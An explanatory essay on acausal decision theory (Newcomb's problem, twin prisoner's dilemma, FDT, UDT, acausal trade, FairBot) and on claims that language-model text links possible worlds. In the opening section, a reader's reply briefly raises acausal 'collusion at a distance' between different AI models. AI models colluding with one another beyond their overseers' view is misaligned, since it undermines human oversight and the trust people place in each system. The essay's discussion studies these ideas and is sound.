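# Acausal reasoning and the claim that a language model's text can connect possible worlds

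## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

Acausal reasoning is a way of choosing in which an agent gives weight to things that its choice does not cause. In the usual example, you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, and each must decide whether to give something up to help the other. Your choice has no effect on the copy's choice, but the copy thinks as you do, so it will very probably choose the same thing. Some decision theorists hold that you should take this into account when you choose, and others disagree. Writers have since extended the idea to distant civilisations, software agents, and agents whose existence is only a guess.

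Acausal reasoning can lead to a much larger claim when it is applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The claim is that a model's text connects our world with other possible worlds, because the text comes from them or because agents in them can act on us through it. There is no canonical version of this claim. Its parts appear in separate essays and forum threads, written by people who often meant something narrower.

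### Four readings of the claim

On the correlation reading, a model's text is a choice that correlates with choices other agents make elsewhere. Two copies of a model given similar prompts will tend to write similar things without any contact. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) describes acausal interactions as those "where agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action". A reader who replied to Chan raised "collusion at a distance" between different models, and thought it would require further, possibly quite advanced, capabilities as well as a leaning towards cooperation. Neither Chan's description nor the reader's example requires a second universe.

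In the sampling reading, the connection lies in the text's content, which describes another world or is a sample of what goes on in one. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to the essays of the pseudonymous writer Janus, comes close to this when it describes a model's branching predictions as "an indeterministic window into ways the future may have played out". But *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a short post recommending one of the essays, calls the picture an analogy and a "playful metaphysical frame".

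The influence reading, on which an agent in another world affects ours through the text, is by far the strongest claim. *Acausal communication between isolated universes*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is the closest discussion, though it doesn't cover language models. It describes two universes, each with a complex creature that talks to a simpler stand-in for the other, and considers whether the two complex creatures thereby communicate. Applying this to a chatbot would require showing that the chatbot's output matches what some distant agent would say, as the stand-in's output matches its original's, and nobody in the thread tries to show this.

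The last reading, the feedback reading, is that the text affects later readers and later models. People publish what a model wrote, other people read it, and developers may collect it as training data. For example, an OpenAI model wrote almost all of the essay *Language Ex Machina*, while Janus chose among its drafts. A commenter who had noticed the dead links and a fake quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman complained that the essay's falsehoods were now "out there, poisoning the web". These are ordinary causal effects, so the feedback reading could be true and important even if there were no acausal relations.

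### Cause, correlation and common cause

*Causal Universes* (Yudkowsky, 2012) loosely defines causality as "stuff that makes stuff happen and happens because of other stuff". The definition is deliberately broad. If a wizard waves a wand and a rock therefore floats, the wand caused the floating, even if it did so by magic. By the same standard, an unknown force that carried messages from another universe into a chatbot would be a cause, however strange. "Acausal" therefore applies where there is no signal, not where the signal is strange.

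Correlation is a weaker relation than causation. Two things correlate when learning about one changes how probable the other is, and this can happen even if neither affects the other. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, listen to the same radio forecast every morning, and it promises rain on half of all days. Each of them takes an umbrella nine times in ten when it promises rain, and one time in ten when it doesn't. Ben therefore carries an umbrella on half of all days, but if you see Ana with one, the chance that Ben has one too rises to 82 per cent. Ana's choice doesn't affect Ben's. The forecast is their common cause, an earlier factor that influences both and so makes them correlate. Once you have heard the forecast yourself, seeing Ana's umbrella doesn't change the chance that Ben has one.

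Now suppose you push an umbrella into Ana's hands on the way out, whatever the forecast was. The chance that Ben has one stays at 50 per cent. Statisticians distinguish seeing Ana's umbrella, which they call conditioning, from supplying it, which they call intervening. Conditioning on a fact means treating it as evidence about what produced it, while intervening means setting the fact from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes.

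The copy in the other room resembles Ben. You and the copy share a common cause, the process that built you both, so your choices match. Acausal influence is the relation that makes another agent's choice more likely to match yours even though neither choice causes the other. The name is slightly misleading because nothing travels between the agents. Cases that look more exotic at first can also involve a common cause. In a comment on *Acausal communication between isolated universes*, the post's writer explained that the two universes might once have been a single universe that split, and granted that, in a technical sense, they are therefore not causally isolated.

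### What "world" can mean

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be. There is one in which you skipped breakfast today, and one in which the Earth never formed. *All the Logically Possible Worlds*, a chapter by the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, describes possible worlds as maximally specific possibilities for the cosmos as a whole. Most philosophers use them to reason about what might have been, and either leave their nature open or treat them as abstract things, such as sets of sentences. David Lewis thought other possible worlds are as real as ours. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker, 2014) describes his view that ours is one of a vast plurality of worlds, "all causally and spatiotemporally isolated from one another".

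This isolation follows from Lewis's definition of a world, on which two things belong to the same world exactly when some distance in space and time relates them. Butterfield, in *The Multiverse*, adds the plausible premise that a cause must stand in some such relation to its effect, so no cause can cross from one world to another. He prefers this to the quicker argument that other worlds are abstract and so cannot cause anything. That argument is hard to reconcile with truths like "this short-circuit could have caused a fire", which seem to need causes inside other worlds. Lewis also had an independent proof from a theory of causation. He accepted the odd-sounding consequence that if a special telescope showed you a place where Napoleon had conquered everything, you would be looking at a remote part of our own world. So if "world" is meant in Lewis's sense, the influence reading fails regardless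 of how language models work.

A quantum branch is different from a possible world. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of one physical reality. A physical process called decoherence keeps the branches apart. Butterfield explains it with electrons fired at a barrier with two slits. In a near-perfect vacuum, the electrons build up a pattern of many bands on a screen behind the barrier, which shows that both routes contributed. If air is let in, collisions with its molecules wash the bands out into two humps, one behind each slit, as if each electron had taken a single route. Everyday objects interact with air and light all the time, so an observer in one branch finds no trace of the others. This isolation is extremely good in practice, but it is not guaranteed by definition. Everett's interpretation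 is disputed, and Butterfield does not believe it.

Cosmologists use a third sense, in which a world is a region of space too far away for us to interact with. In some theories of inflation, a brief and violent expansion of the early universe, our region is one bubble among many. Butterfield notes that one could in principle trace a causal path from our bubble back to the inflationary period and forward again into another bubble, though the link is extremely tenuous. These regions share a past with us and presumably the same basic physics, and if space is large enough, some of them may contain agents who think much as we do. The correlation reading fits this sense best.

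The two remaining senses involve no distant places. A predictor, which can be a person or a program, often weighs several hypotheses about what produced its data, and each hypothesis can be called a "world". Someone who opens a letter and reads "Your account has been suspended" may consider a world in which a bank wrote it and a world in which a swindler did. Each world affects the prediction in proportion to the weight the predictor gives it. This is the only sense in which another world's content plainly bears on what a model writes, although the cause is a computation in our own world.

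Finally, a "world" may be just one continuation of a text. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, treat language models as "multiverse generators" and built a writing tool that lets an author explore several continuations of a story. Janus likewise uses the "multiverse" of a document to refer to the drafts the model produced and the later drafts that grew out of them.

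### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the function does, and they do not change in ordinary use. The input is a prompt split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The output is the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

To get text out of these probabilities, a program has to pick. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes the step as

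$$w_i = \text{Sample}\big(P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\; r_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the next token, $P$ is the model's set of probabilities given all the tokens so far, and $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In one of Simmons's examples the prompt is "flip a coin", and the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. A simple way to pick is to write "Heads" if the random number falls below 0.51 and "Tails" otherwise. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until it stops. A program can also do without the draw and always take the likeliest token, in which case this nearly fair coin lands heads every time.

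Simmons treats the prompt and the random numbers as the inputs of a causal model and the tokens that follow as its effects. If the weights, the prompt and the random numbers are fixed, so is the text. On the influence reading, whatever influences the text must therefore act through one of these or interfere with the machine. The correlation reading doesn't require this, because a correlation needs no causal path into the machine.

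The random numbers used in the draw generally come from an ordinary algorithm, and two drafts differ because the algorithm started from different values. So the draw also doesn't split the universe in any sense that matters here. One reader of *Language Ex Machina* enjoyed the essay until it began to mix up quantum and classical uncertainty, which is easy to do when using the word "multiverse".

With the weights frozen, the prompt can be studied as an ordinary cause of the output. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) describes its effects on properties of the output as a whole, such as how changing the prompt alters the probability that the text is about politics or has a conservative tone. The user intervenes by setting the prompt, but the model in effect conditions on it, because its probabilities come from training on documents whose openings were evidence about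 how they continued. If a user types the first line of an invented newspaper report, the model will continue it much as it would continue a real one.

Base models, such as GPT-3, are language models that developers have trained only to predict text. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* outlines three steps for making a chatbot. Developers train a base model, prompt it to play the part of an assistant, and then reward and penalise its answers until it plays that part by default. Most of the chatbot's knowledge of the world still comes from the first step. The distinction matters for the claim because people began to talk about windows onto other futures when discussing base models, while an assistant is easier to describe as an agent that makes choices.

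### Four rules for choosing

Even if a model's output or a person's decision correlates with choices elsewhere, decision theorists disagree about whether the chooser should care. Four of their rules matter most here. The first two use expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.
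- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act that gives the highest expected value when you condition on having done it.
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT): follow the policy that looked best before you made any observations.

Someone who follows CDT can accept the feedback reading, since it concerns only effects. They can also grant that the correlation reading is true but see no reason to act differently, because their choice has no effect on what the copy in the other room does. Under the other three rules, the correlation can itself be a reason to act differently. All four rules lead to the same act in most everyday situations, and their defenders argue over constructed cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor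 has already filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of what you will choose.

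## How can a choice matter to something it does not cause?

Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced philosophers to a being whose predictions of your choices have, so far as you know, never been wrong. In the usual version of the problem, you face two boxes. A clear box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

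Let $q$ be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose that it is the same whichever choice you make. To apply EDT, assume that you have taken an option and ask how likely the million then is. If you take one box, the chance is $q$. If you take both, it is $1-q$, because the opaque box is then full only if the predictor got you wrong. The expected values in dollars are

$$V(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

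$$V(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q) + 1{,}000$$

Taking one box is worth more than taking both when $2{,}000{,}000\,q$ exceeds 1,001,000, or $q$ exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, consider a predictor who is right nine times in ten, and find that one box is worth 900,000 dollars and both are worth 101,000.

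A CDT agent calculates differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that a rational person considers what would happen if they performed each act. Taking both boxes would not empty the opaque one, so the CDT agent uses the same probability $p$ that the opaque box is full when evaluating either option. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is worth a thousand dollars more for every value of $p$. The comparison does not involve $q$, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor.

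### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy of you can serve the same purpose as this predictor, which nobody actually has. Suppose that in the two rooms from earlier, each of you can give up one dollar so that the other gets two. Giving up the dollar counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. You play once, and each of you cares only about your own money. The table lists your result first.

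| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 / 1 | −1 / 2 |
| **You defect** | 2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

You are a dollar better off if you defect, whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, so you both end up with nothing when you could each have had a dollar.

For EDT, let $a$ be the chance that the twin cooperates given that you do, and $b$ the chance that it cooperates given that you don't. Then

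$$V(\text{cooperate}) = a \cdot 1 + (1-a)\cdot(-1) = 2a - 1$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = b \cdot 2 + (1-b)\cdot 0 = 2b$$

Cooperating is worth more when $2a - 1 > 2b$, that is, when $a - b > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

So an EDT agent's decision depends on how strongly the twin's choice correlates with its own, not on how generous the twin is. A generous stranger who cooperates four times in five whatever the agent does has $a = b = 0.8$, so the agent defects, which has an expected payoff of 1.6 dollars, against 0.6 for cooperating. With a perfect copy, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the agent gets one dollar by cooperating and nothing by defecting. With a rough copy that has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, cooperating is still better (0.8 dollars against 0.4), but if $b$ rises to 0.6, defecting is better (1.2 dollars against 0.8).

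The same rule gives the threshold in Newcomb's problem. An agent can give up an amount $c$, and a benefit $B$ that it does not cause is more likely if it does. An EDT agent gives up $c$ when the probability of $B$ if it does exceeds the probability if it doesn't by more than $c/B$. For the twins, $c/B$ is one half. For the boxes, $c/B$ is one thousandth and the difference in probability is $q - (1-q)$, so $q$ must exceed 0.5005, as before.

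Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. His argument does not depend on his view that other possible worlds are real. In his version, each of two prisoners can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. Nobody has to predict anything in advance. It is enough that some process you can't affect would be a fair guide to your choice, and the best such process is a replica of you facing a replica of your problem. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person. Lewis derived the threshold of 0.5005 for this version and noted that a very unreliable replica could meet it. With smaller prizes the replica has to be better. In the one-dollar game above, the chance that the twin matches you, averaged over your two options, must exceed 75 per cent.

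### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued for cooperation without using probabilities. He imagined "superrational" players, who rely on reasoning alone, know that the others do too, know that the others know it, and so on. If they all face the same situation, a valid argument that convinces one must convince them all, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So either all the players cooperate or all defect. Since each player does better if all cooperate, each cooperates.

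*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) turns this into a procedure for symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs. The procedure discards every outcome in which the players choose differently, which leaves 1 / 1 and 0 / 0 in the table above, and selects the best of the rest. Standard game theory instead uses the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody could do better by changing their own move while everyone else's stays the same. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

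Hofstadter knew that his argument sounded like telepathy, but denied that it involved any. Suppose sealed envelopes hold other people's answers to the same division problem. You are about to write 49, but you check your working and correct it to 39. You now expect the envelopes to contain 39 too, though their contents haven't changed.

Hofstadter also tried a version of the game on 20 friends, each of whom sent in a single move to play against the other 19. Two cooperators got three dollars each, and two defectors got one each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got five and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would have received 57 dollars if all had cooperated, and 19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal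 as a defector. One of the defectors had come close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. Then he worked out his best reply to that and defected, as if his final choice were not typical too.

Superrationality assumes that the players all reason alike and know it, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that such players are hard to find, even among Hofstadter's clever friends. EDT probably wouldn't have helped him either. With $a$ and $b$ defined as before, cooperating is worth $3a$ against each opponent and defecting is worth $1 + 4b$. A friend who put $a$ at 40 per cent and $b$ at 25 per cent would have expected 1.20 dollars from cooperating and 2.00 from defecting.

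### The route through a shared procedure

FDT also leads to cooperation with a twin, and it doesn't need a group of ideal reasoners. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* set out a forerunner that already recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the one-shot dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If you and your twin run the same decision function, both your choices depend on it in this way. An FDT agent therefore chooses the best output for the function, and it cooperates because "cooperate" brings a dollar and "defect" brings nothing. In Newcomb's problem,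 the predictor's model of you takes the place of the twin.

An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate too. EDT and FDT differ when things correlate without a shared computation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. FDT agents ignore correlations like this when they compare their options.

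The calculator example also shows that acausal influence may not always need a common cause. Two calculators on Earth share much of their history, as a person and their copy do. But Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. Their displays would agree even though no earlier event had caused them to. If decision procedures are like arithmetic in this respect, choices could correlate between "worlds" in the sense of distant regions, even ones with no relevant shared past. The thought experiment offers no evidence about whether any aliens actually decide things as we do.

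A serious difficulty for FDT is that an agent comparing her options must imagine her function giving an output that it doesn't give. Since logic fixes the output, at least one of the scenarios she considers is impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such scenarios, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They also treat the scenarios as tools for thinking, so an FDT agent who imagines a world with an empty box need not believe that such a world exists.

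UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, differs from EDT and CDT in how it handles observations. The difference shows up if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in only if it expects you to leave the thousand behind when you see the million. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since they already know what they will get. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates that such agents average only 11,000 dollars against a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, because the million is almost never there. A UDT agent leaves the thousand, since that was the better policy before she looked, and averages about 990,000 dollars. FDT agents do the same.

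Ignoring observations makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because there is nothing to observe before you choose. UDT leads to cooperation there because it, too, treats you as choosing for every instance of your algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues caution that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but think both are meant to capture the same kind of dependence.

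### Where each theory acts on the graph

An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, which stands for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind a decision $D$ is the agent's decision rule, written $\tilde D$. In Newcomb's problem, two paths run from the rule to the payoff $U$:

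$$\tilde D \to D \to U$$

$$\tilde D \to \tilde P \to P \to U$$

On the upper path, your rule produces your decision, which determines whether you get the thousand. On the lower path, your rule shapes the predictor's method $\tilde P$ and therefore the prediction $P$, which determines whether you get the million. MacDermott and colleagues can then say exactly what each kind of agent does.

- An EDT agent conditions on $D$. Learning the decision tells her about the rule behind it, and therefore about the prediction and the million.
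- A CDT agent intervenes on $D$. This cuts the arrow from $\tilde D$ to $D$, so the decision carries no information about the prediction, and only the thousand is at stake.
- An FDT agent intervenes on $\tilde D$. The consequences run down both paths.

The twins' decision rules can be represented in a physical graph or a logical one. In the physical graph, both rules have a common cause, the source code they came from, and tampering with your copy of the rule would leave the twin's unchanged. The logical graph adds an arrow from your rule to the twin's, because if the code gave a different result for you, it would give a different result for the twin too. FDT uses the logical graph. The updateless form of CDT in the table chooses a rule and ignores observations, but it uses the physical graph.

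| Theory | Operation on the graph | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on $D$ and on what you have seen | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on $D$ and condition on what you have seen | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on $\tilde D$ in the physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on $\tilde D$ in the logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

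Updateless CDT gets the million from the predictor but still defects against its twin. So choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation; the logical arrow is also needed. That arrow has the least support of any part of the picture. In principle, researchers can find physical causes by assigning acts to people at random and watching what follows. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would discover logical causes, and suggest that an updateless form of EDT would probably work as well in practice. The graphs make the disagreement precise, but someone who rejects the arrow has no reason to accept the conclusions that depend on it.

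### Dominance and the million dollars

Lewis would have defected against an exact copy. He thought defecting was rational for two prisoners "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike", because defecting dominates cooperating. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the rest of the world is like. Your partner will or won't defect regardless of what you do, and in either case you are better off defecting than if you had cooperated.

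Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes your choice while holding the twin's fixed. They liken that to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when the sum is still 7336. If you hold the match between the twins fixed instead, cooperating is better. Every theory therefore has its own version of dominance, and none of these versions is neutral between the theories. I think this reply shows that dominance is not an independent argument for CDT. It doesn't show that we should hold the match fixed, which a defender of CDT will deny.

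People who take one box can also point out that they are the ones who leave with a million dollars. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that when he and others like him chose, there was no million for them to take, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. He quoted Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that irrationality will pay well if a good predictor chooses to reward it.

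Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the reward in Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what you will choose, however you arrive at the choice. Anyone who predictably takes one box can win. They contrast this with a predictor that pays only people who follow the rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Those people would get rich, but this wouldn't be evidence that the rule is good. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define a fair problem precisely.

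They also describe a case in which a CDT agent acts against her own beliefs. Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow wherever she is. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs a thousand dollars. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so CDT favours Aleppo, but once she expects to flee, it favours Damascus. One proposed repair lets her settle into uncertainty, with a 50.05 per cent chance of staying. Someone then offers her, for one dollar, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The coin would give her a real 50 per cent chance of surviving, and she values survival at a million dollars. She refuses it because she treats Death's location as independent of hers, and so calculates that she already has about that chance. This is harder to dismiss than the complaint about riches, since she herself believes that she will certainly die without the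 coin.

### Managing the news

The standard objection to EDT is that it recommends what Lewis called "managing the news", which means doing something because it would be a good sign, even though it would do no good. Yudkowsky and Soares support this objection with the example of a blackmail letter. Suppose you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you a million dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter only if either you have no termites and will pay a thousand dollars on receiving it, or you have termites and will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it is infested. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

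A defender of EDT can answer by evaluating policies before any letter arrives. Let $t$ be the chance of termites. Someone with a policy of paying gets a letter only when the house is sound, and expects to lose $1{,}000{,}000\,t + 1{,}000\,(1-t)$. Someone with a policy of refusing expects to lose $1{,}000{,}000\,t$. Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing, although correlations still count as reasons under it. The letter case is a good argument against updating on the letter before you choose, but a weaker one against cooperating with a twin, since neither of you has received any news.

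### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only one per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth a thousand dollars to you, and escaping the cancer is worth a million. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't cause the lesion. An EDT agent is usually said to abstain, because smoking would be a sign of having the lesion. The probabilities and payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper used this parallel to argue that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke.

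The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with an argument now called the tickle defence. The lesion presumably works by giving you a craving, which you can notice. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once you feel the craving, your chance of having the lesion is 80 per cent, and smoking doesn't change that. So an EDT agent can smoke. The craving plays the same role as the radio forecast in the case of Ana and Ben.

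However, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the defence can also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes. If you already know which way you lean, and the predictor relied on that leaning, then acting on it gives you no further evidence about the million. The defence doesn't help with the termite letter either, where an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. For the twins, a lot depends on how much you can know about yourself before you choose. MacDermott and colleagues stipulate that you know your opponent runs your code but can find out what the code does only by deciding, so your choice is still evidence about your twin's. It might not be if you could first predict your choice from your own inclinations.

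Yudkowsky and Soares regard the smoking lesion as badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it. They note that if everyone followed EDT and abstained, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They also use binding contracts to distinguish the problem from Newcomb's. A CDT agent would sign a contract to take only one box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse a contract not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health. The difference is that the predictor responds to what she is going to do, while the lesion doesn't. Some defenders of CDT accept all this and still hold that if you never signed, you should take both boxes.

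### Is "control" the right word?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that you should cooperate with a perfect twin. In his essay *Can you control the past?*, he argues that "you can write on whiteboards light-years away", because a deterministic copy of you with the same inputs will write on its board whatever you write on yours. He describes this as a kind of magic and as control over something you do not cause. But he doesn't think you can change the past the way you can change what is in your fridge. On his view, if a process on Monday already determined your choice on Friday, then by choosing on Friday you settle what that process was always going to produce, without changing what happened on Monday.

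A reader objected that it would be more accurate to say that the past controls you, or that your action and the past merely correlate. Carlsmith replied that he wasn't especially attached to the word "control" and cared more about whether CDT is wrong. *Notes on can you control the past*, a set of comments addressed to him, attributes the sense of magic to a faulty framing. "Control" seems misleading to me here, because someone who controls a crane can lift its arm while keeping their own still, but you can't get the twin to cooperate while you defect. The relation is also symmetric, so the twin has exactly as much control over you as you have over it.

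The two sides disagree about whether you have a reason to do something because a good result goes with it, when doing it will not bring that result about. Lewis was willing to suppose that the twins will certainly decide alike, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no signal passes between them. How strongly decisions are correlated in a given case is a question of fact. Researchers can test it on copies of a language model, but can only guess at it for strangers who might strike a bargain without meeting. Even a perfect correlation would not settle the dispute. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

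## Can agents that never interact make a bargain?

In acausal trade, two agents with no contact each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Neither has any direct evidence that the other exists, whereas a twin in the prisoner's dilemma knows exactly whom it is playing against. The "worlds" in this debate are usually distant regions of space, and sometimes quantum branches. Nobody could observe both sides of such a trade, so the case for it depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

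### Four inferences and a price

Suppose a civilisation of foresters wants forests to exist, and a civilisation of composers wants music to exist. Each cares about this everywhere in the universe, including places it will never see. The foresters have already covered their planet with trees, so another wood would add little, but nobody there has written a symphony. The composers' planet is full of concert halls, but its hills are bare. If the foresters wrote some music and the composers planted some trees, both would be better off.

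The foresters can't propose this to anyone. They have to infer four things.

1. Agents like the composers probably exist. The size of the universe might suggest this, along with whatever the foresters know about how intelligence evolves.
2. The composers want music, even in places they will never visit.
3. The composers could plant forests, and would do so in return for music.
4. Whether the composers plant them depends on a prediction of what the foresters will do.

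The composers have to work out the same things about the foresters. The fourth inference is the hardest to support. Writing music would gain the foresters nothing if the composers would plant trees regardless, or would never plant any.

Now suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 5 to the side that receives it. As in the twins' game, let $a$ be the chance that the composers help if the foresters do, and $b$ the chance that they help if the foresters don't. The difference must again exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, so helping pays when

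$$a - b > \tfrac{1}{5}$$

A CDT agent ignores this threshold and never helps.

Because the uncertainties multiply, $a - b$ can fall short of one fifth even when each inference is probably right. Suppose each of the four inferences has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are. Suppose also that if all four are right, the composers help exactly when the foresters do, and that otherwise the foresters' choice makes no difference to what the composers do. Then $a - b$ is $0.7^4$, or about 0.24, and the trade is barely worth making. At 65 per cent each, $a - b$ is about 0.18, which is below one fifth, so the foresters should not make the trade.

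### Simulating the other side

The composers could make their conduct depend on the foresters' by simulating them. But the simulated foresters would be simulating the composers, who would be simulating the foresters, and so on. Computer scientists study this problem with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two programs that each simulate the other before moving fall into an infinite regress.

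Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running a simulation. The copy that was simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real programs. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. At that value, the program always helps an opponent that helps and has a 5 per cent chance of helping one that always defects, so $a - b$ is 0.95.

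The method fails with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of those simulations starts nearly two more on average, and the total grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Civilisations out of contact have no obvious source for such a list. However, a version without the list also works if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players. That is a fairly natural assumption for regions that can't affect each other.

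A much bigger obstacle is that the foresters don't have the composers' code, while these programs receive their opponent's code at the start of the game. The foresters would have to work out from scratch how the composers think, and then simulate that thinking accurately enough to learn what the composers would do.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

An agent might prove something about its opponent without running it. The simplest such program cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two exact copies cooperate, but if someone writes the same program slightly differently, the two versions defect against each other.

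Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, since each needs a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a similar case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes' discussion, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

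The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$", and $\vdash$ for "the system can prove that". The theorem is

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Let $P$ be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of $P$, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $P$ will be true. The proof system the programs use can prove this conditional from their code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $P$, so the FairBots find a proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation.

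Critch and colleagues explain the theorem with a sentence that refers to itself, $\Psi$: "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose the agents have verified $\Psi$. They can also verify that they have done so, and from these two facts they can verify that they will cooperate. Since they are built to cooperate once they have verified that they will, they do. So if they verify $\Psi$, they cooperate, which is what $\Psi$ asserts. This proves $\Psi$, and the agents can find the same proof, so they cooperate.

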